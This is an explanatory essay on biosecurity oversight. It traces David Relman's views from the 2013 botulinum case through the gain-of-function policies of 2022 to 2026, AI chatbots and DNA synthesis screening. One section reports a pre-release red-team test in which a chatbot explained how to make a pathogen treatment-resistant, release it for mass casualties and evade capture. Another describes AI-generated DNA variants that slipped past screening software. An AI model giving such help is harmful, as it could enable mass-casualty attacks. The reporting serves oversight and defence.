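In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They believed no existing antitoxin worked against it, so they published without its genetic sequence. Relman supported them in an accompanying editorial, *"Inconvenient Truths" in the Pursuit of Scientific Knowledge and Public Health*, and told WKNO FM (2013) that they had been "responsible and prudent."

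Relman hoped the discovery of a new botulinum toxin would become a "valuable test case" for limiting communication only long enough to develop countermeasures, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. He placed the toxin's genetic sequence in a "gray area," too sensitive for unrestricted publication but unsuited to national security classification. Paul Keim, NSABB's former chair, saw the episode as evidence of a "culture of responsibility" among scientists, according to ScienceBlog.

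The case soon looked less reassuring. Other botulism experts had trouble getting the information, and one German researcher told WGBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) that he had repeatedly asked for the sequence and not received it. NPR (2014) reported that when CDC scientists were able to test the toxin, they found that the existing antitoxin protected mice. Federal officials had not recommended the secrecy.

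Withholding the sequence was defensible while the toxin seemed untreatable, but it was a mistake to leave out specialists who could have checked that belief sooner. Relman had asked for limited communication, which requires someone to decide who gets access. In this case, the discoverers largely made that decision themselves.

### Deliberate misuse, 2016

After several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the debate moved toward biosafety. It centered on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, and usually on experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. In *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately*, Inglesby and Relman (2016) argued that people were paying too little attention to intentional harm. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, had welcomed the government's 2012 policy because it moved review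 to an earlier stage.

Inglesby and Relman wrote that the danger could not be dismissed just because biological weapons had not been used in recent history. They wanted decisions about potential pandemic pathogens to consider possible misuse by terrorists or nations. This applied the 2010 scheme to a particular kind of experiment, because even a laboratory with an excellent safety record can publish something that increases an attacker's capability.

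Their argument shows that the probability isn't zero, but a funding agency can't use it to estimate how large the probability is. Small attacks had happened, including the anthrax letters and a religious group's contamination of salad bars in Oregon in 1984. Neither shows that an attacker could make or control a pandemic virus. Even a low probability could matter, though, because the possible consequences are so large.

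### Buying time with gray-area research

In January 2017 Relman and Imperiale, who had voted differently on Fouchier's paper, presented a joint proposal to the National Academies. In *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Science Research* (2017), they argued that open publication and classification were no longer enough. For a small but growing gray area, they wanted a third option that would give approved people the information first and everyone else later.

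This was a clear change from 2006, when the committee Relman led with Lemon had supported unrestricted fundamental research. Relman and Imperiale now thought that the line between fundamental and applied work had blurred. To help identify the gray area they used four criteria from a 1982 National Academies report, known as the Corson report. All four had to apply:

- the research has dual-use or military applications
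- those applications could follow quickly
- publication could give adversaries a short-term advantage
- adversaries are not believed to have the information already

The criteria are narrower than a general worry about misuse, but applying them still requires judgment. NSABB had split over Fouchier's paper partly because its members disagreed about the second criterion.

Relman and Imperiale preferred the word "management" to "control" because they expected permanent secrecy to fail. Temporary secrecy would give others time to reduce the danger before the information was released. A group with expertise in science, public health, security, policy and ethics would oversee access, perhaps through the world's science academies. Oversight would cover private as well as public research and would ideally begin well before a manuscript existed. Self-regulation remained their ideal, but they described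 it as "ad hoc," a much less favorable assessment than Relman's in 2010.

At the National Academies' meetings, Imperiale argued that the United States had lost the technological lead it held in the 1980s, so it had more reason to slow access to dangerous information. Other participants concluded instead that American restrictions achieve less if other countries can produce and publish the same results, and that the effort might be better spent on countermeasures.

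Philip Campbell, editor of *Nature*, had already given the Academies several practical objections in July 2016. His journal had decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. He asked who would hold the missing data, who would choose the recipients and by what criteria, and how a university could keep the material confidential once it arrived. He added that leaving out methods would make it harder for other scientists to review or repeat the work, and that young researchers might avoid a field in which they couldn't be sure of publishing or getting credit.

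The proposed oversight group at least partly settles who decides. Limiting release only temporarily also reduces the harm to replication, because other scientists would eventually see the methods. Confidentiality and the law are harder problems. The National Academies noted that such restrictions would require a new statute or a change to the Reagan-era directive, and that researchers who voluntarily accept limits on publication could bring their work under export controls. Inder Verma, of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, raised the further problem that authors can post a paper on a public preprint server before any reviewer has seen it.

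## Calls for risk-based oversight, from 2015 to AI in 2026

In 2015, before he and Imperiale proposed a way to manage gray-area research, Relman called in *Science* for new leadership in biological oversight. He wrote with two Stanford colleagues, the biosecurity researcher Megan Palmer and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. They also wanted "a sober assessment of the legacy of Asilomar," according to *A More Systematic Approach to Biological Risk*, a summary from CISAC, the Stanford security center that Relman then co-directed.

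The 1975 Asilomar conference produced guidelines for recombinant DNA that scientists were still using forty years later. It also left scientists in the field mostly responsible for judging risk. Palmer thought self-governance was essential, but warned in Stanford News' *U.S. needs a new approach for governance of risky research* that, left unchecked, it could lead to a "culture of invincibility over time." She wanted people besides technical experts to help assess the risks.

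Relman called the existing system "piecemeal, ad hoc and uncoordinated." Fukuyama said one reason was that many agencies had some responsibility for safety but also had other interests. NIH, for example, was trying to promote research while stopping the dangerous kind. Relman also worried about recent experiments. In one, a team seeking a better model of human disease engineered a virus that caused cancer in mice. Relman considered the virus very dangerous and said the team had shown others how to make similar ones.

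The three authors recommended putting a senior official, such as a special assistant to the president, in charge of safety and security across the life sciences, supported by a committee. This official would coordinate the agencies and the regulatory powers needed to hold laboratories accountable and make them share information. They also wanted investment in research centers to study oversight. Fukuyama called for international cooperation so that countries wouldn't race each other into risky work. He thought the country generally had too much regulation, and admitted that calling for a new regulator was "a big step."

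A single official could close gaps between agencies, but only while a president wants one. In 2025 several top biosecurity experts left the executive branch, including the leading scientist on the National Security Council. Nobody had replaced them by April 2026, according to a *New York Times* report that The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. A White House official replied that some staff at the White House and several agencies were working on biodefense. By August the administration was reviving biosecurity work it had cut, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

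People still disagree about Asilomar. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees its legacy as an approach to scientific self-regulation more than any specific rule, and that approach is what worried Palmer. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* gives a more favorable account, in which the fears about new microbes were greatly overstated and loosening the guidelines helped molecular biology transform medicine. That account is a good argument for relaxing rules as evidence comes in, but it is less reassuring about experiments that are expected to make a pathogen spread more easily, because they are dangerous when they succeed.

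Relman continued to work within the Asilomar tradition. At a summit in February 2025 marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, he and Andrew Weber chaired the discussions on pathogen research and bioweapons. One result was a public statement against developing, stockpiling or using biological weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

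### The 2022 proposals

In early 2022, NIH and the White House began reviewing the DURC policy and a 2017 policy on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These pathogens are highly transmissible and virulent microbes that research has made more so. Only HHS had put the 2017 policy into effect.

That December, *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) recommended changes for the review to make. Relman was a co-author, along with Anita Cicero, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby.

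They wanted the DURC policy to apply to all human pathogens instead of 15 agents, and to animal and plant pathogens as well, since a crop or livestock disease can threaten the food supply. They also wanted the pandemic policy to cover any work reasonably expected to make a pathogen spread efficiently between people, even if the pathogen is only modestly virulent. COVID-19 was their evidence. It killed fewer than 1 percent of the people it infected, whereas the Sudan species of Ebola has killed more than half of known patients, yet COVID-19 caused far more deaths. (The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because one counts all infections and the other only identified cases, but the gap is too large for that to matter.)

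Their test for an experiment was whether its expected product could spread despite the available countermeasures and make many people seriously ill. Unlike a list, this test applies to microbes that nobody has named yet, and its answer can change as vaccines and treatments change. Casadevall and Relman had complained in 2010 that a list of names leaves out the host, which this test takes into account.

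The test is harder to apply than a list. Pannu and colleagues partly acknowledged this, writing that current methods can't predict well how much an experiment will increase transmissibility. The National Research Council made a similar point in 2010 when it defended naming specific agents in the select agent regulations. But a review panel, unlike a criminal law, can work with an expert's estimate. Pannu and colleagues thought the uncertainty justified more caution, because even a pathogen with modest transmissibility can do great damage. In each of the last four influenza pandemics, an infected person passed the virus to fewer than two others on average.

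Pannu and colleagues wanted independent, government-led reviews that included experts from outside government. Anyone whose agency might fund or take part in a project would have to withdraw from the decision, and the government would publish the reviewers' names, the assessments and any dissenting opinions. At the time, HHS used only government reviewers and didn't publish their names.

Reviewers would look for evidence behind the claimed benefits, and would ask how critical the information was and whether a safer experiment could provide comparable information. In 2022, Pannu and colleagues complained that scientists sometimes described risky projects as important for vaccine development without supporting the claim. Relman had made a similar point at a National Academies workshop in December 2014, where his considerations for assessing risk included alternative approaches and the fair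 distribution of risks and benefits around the world, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Pannu and colleagues acknowledged that no formula could weigh risks against benefits, but hoped published decisions would accumulate into something like case law.

They also wanted the rules to cover every federal agency, privately funded research, and experiments that scientists think of after winning a grant. Journals and preprint servers would require proof that the government had reviewed the relevant work or found that it needed no review.

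### The burden on harmless work

One objection to wider rules is that they catch much harmless research and slow the study of diseases the country needs to prepare for. Pannu and colleagues suggested that this concern was probably why the government had kept the earlier policies narrow. They answered that widening the scope would send more proposals to review without necessarily stopping them. They also believed that scientists could make major advances against pathogens without raising the chance of a pandemic, and that reviews could prompt ideas for safer methods.

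This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a slow review can itself do harm. The paper didn't estimate how many projects its rules would cover, and HHS and NIH had not published the cost or staffing of the reviews they already ran. The paper did say that a larger program would need more resources. Without them, a laboratory might wait months for permission to do harmless work.

### What the government adopted

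The White House science office released a new policy in May 2024, the month Relman joined the separate White House office for pandemic preparedness. The policy combined the DURC and pandemic rules, applied to all federal agencies that fund such work, and covered projects from proposal to completion. The Congressional Research Service expected that more research might count as DURC under it. These changes were close to what the 2022 authors had wanted, but the policy still depended partly on lists of agents and generally left out private research.

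The federal policy on dual-use research was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research." According to the University of Maine's summary of the agency's notice, NIH ended its support for such research in countries of concern and in other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended its support for the rest.

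The U.S. Government published the replacement in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Officials described it as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, as did Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. That is true of the microbes covered, which now include any biological agent that can cause harm, but the policy keeps the old list of seven worrying experimental outcomes with small changes. A project now counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of those outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences."

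The government will not fund research that meets this definition. If a project only might meet it, a new independent body reviews the plans and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

| Proposal by Relman and his co-authors | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| A senior official in charge (2015) | Changed: the White House coordinates the agencies, but no single official is in charge |
| Cover all pathogens (2022) | Adopted |
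| Decide case by case whether the riskiest work should proceed | Changed: a funding ban for the riskiest work, with review for borderline projects |
| Independent reviewers, including outsiders | Mostly adopted: one body of officials and experts without conflicts of interest, though no explicit quota for outsiders |
| Publish assessments and dissents | Partly adopted: an annual public report on recommendations, with no requirement to publish dissents |
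| Review experiments planned after funding | Adopted: scientists must keep checking, and halt work that may cross the line |
| Cover private research | Mostly dropped: institutions with federal life sciences money must report such work; others need only consider equivalent checks |
| Make publication depend on review | Weakened: journals "should consider" having review procedures |

For the university team that expects its experiments to make a respiratory virus spread more easily, the 2014 policy required a review only if the virus was on the list. Under the 2022 proposals, an independent panel would decide in either case. Under the 2026 policy, the team gets no federal money if the result could have significant negative consequences for society, but under a footnote, officials are to weigh possible medical benefits against those consequences.

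The funding agency still makes the final decision after hearing from the review body, which leaves some of the conflict of interest Fukuyama complained about in 2015.

The policy's wording has worried people on both sides of the debate. Lipsitch, one of the 2022 authors, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). Relman may not share this view. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The text is confusing in places. For example, it allows borderline research to go ahead after review, but its definition of a risk mitigation plan rules out using one to allow such research.

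Oversight already burdens harmless work. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Many of the tuberculosis projects would probably have passed the 2022 test, which took existing treatments into account, though work on drug-resistant strains might not have. ASM (formerly the American Society for Microbiology) said that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

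NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until the new review system was ready. The review body was due by October 18 and guidance to institutions by November 17, but it isn't clear whether agencies met either deadline. NIH has also begun replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines it introduced soon after Asilomar. Its draft, described in *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

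The July policy bans funding for creating mirror organisms. These would be microbes built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life, and some scientists fear they could threaten every kind of living thing. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

Purely computational research is exempt, even if it designs a new biological agent, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Pannu and colleagues had wanted reviewers to consider the misuse of information too, including computational methods for designing pandemic pathogens. The White House science office is instead supposed to set up a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

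### Relman's test of a chatbot

In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired Relman to look for dangers in a chatbot before its public release. One evening, while he was at home, the chatbot explained how to alter a well-known pathogen so that it would resist treatment. It then described how to release the pathogen, cause as many casualties as possible and avoid capture. Relman went for a walk to clear his head. He later told the *Times* that the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," with a "deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling.

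Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other details. He also wouldn't identify the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. He said the company added some safeguards after his testing, but he considered them insufficient.

Relman's account is serious testimony because he has spent decades studying pathogens and could recognize a plausible plan. But it is only one person's description of a conversation that outsiders can't examine, and nobody has publicly established whether the plan would have worked. The confidentiality agreement also leaves the company to judge whether its own fix is good enough. In 2017, Relman and Imperiale had wanted a broader group to oversee decisions about dangerous information.

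Other scientists gave the *Times* more than a dozen conversations with publicly available chatbots. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act. Google added that its latest models refuse the most worrying of these requests. The replies cover only the conversations the newspaper shared, and not Relman's account, because the company behind his chatbot is unknown.

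Some outside experts who read the conversations were more worried. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic."

### How much chatbots help

In Relman's terms, the question is how much a chatbot adds to someone's capability. One study gave leading chatbots difficult questions about laboratory protocols, and ChatGPT did better than 94 percent of expert virologists. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can give expert advice on laboratory problems, but the study didn't test whether a person could carry out that advice with real cells and equipment.

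A laboratory study with novices, backed by AI companies, came closer to answering that question. According to The Star, it found that chatbots could help beginners learn certain skills but were not particularly helpful with the range of complex tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. The two results are compatible because knowing the answer to a technical question is only part of laboratory work. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together.

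Palacios was more concerned about experienced people. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cited Anthropic research in his introduction to a January 2026 interview. In that research, biologists with PhD-level training got meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI help, and the effect grew with each generation of models. Companies have released stronger models since the novice study, so its results can't rule out larger effects today.

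There is also some evidence of attempted misuse. Police in India arrested a physician accused of trying to extract a toxin for an attack, and an investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, the information was already available online. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases, found between December and August, in which people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of them involved researchers seeking help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat and acknowledged that intent was hard to determine. A company may be able to see that a user is asking for dangerous knowledge but not whether that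 user is a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, according to *Risky Business*, a blog from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. That would give a company time to notice a pattern, but it wouldn't help if someone used a downloaded model that no company was monitoring.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, and many of these companies use software to check orders for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers found that AI tools could produce thousands of variant sequences for dangerous agents that the software failed to detect, and they suggested a fix. Someone would still have to make a variant and test whether it worked, but the result shows a familiar weakness of relying on lists, since software that looks for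 known sequences can miss a new one that does the same job.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new DNA screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it will work. Scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has checked. The institute will also test the software and suppliers for weaknesses. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job an approved screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

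The screening requirement does not cover private buyers. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law covering all suppliers, with tests that include AI-designed sequences.
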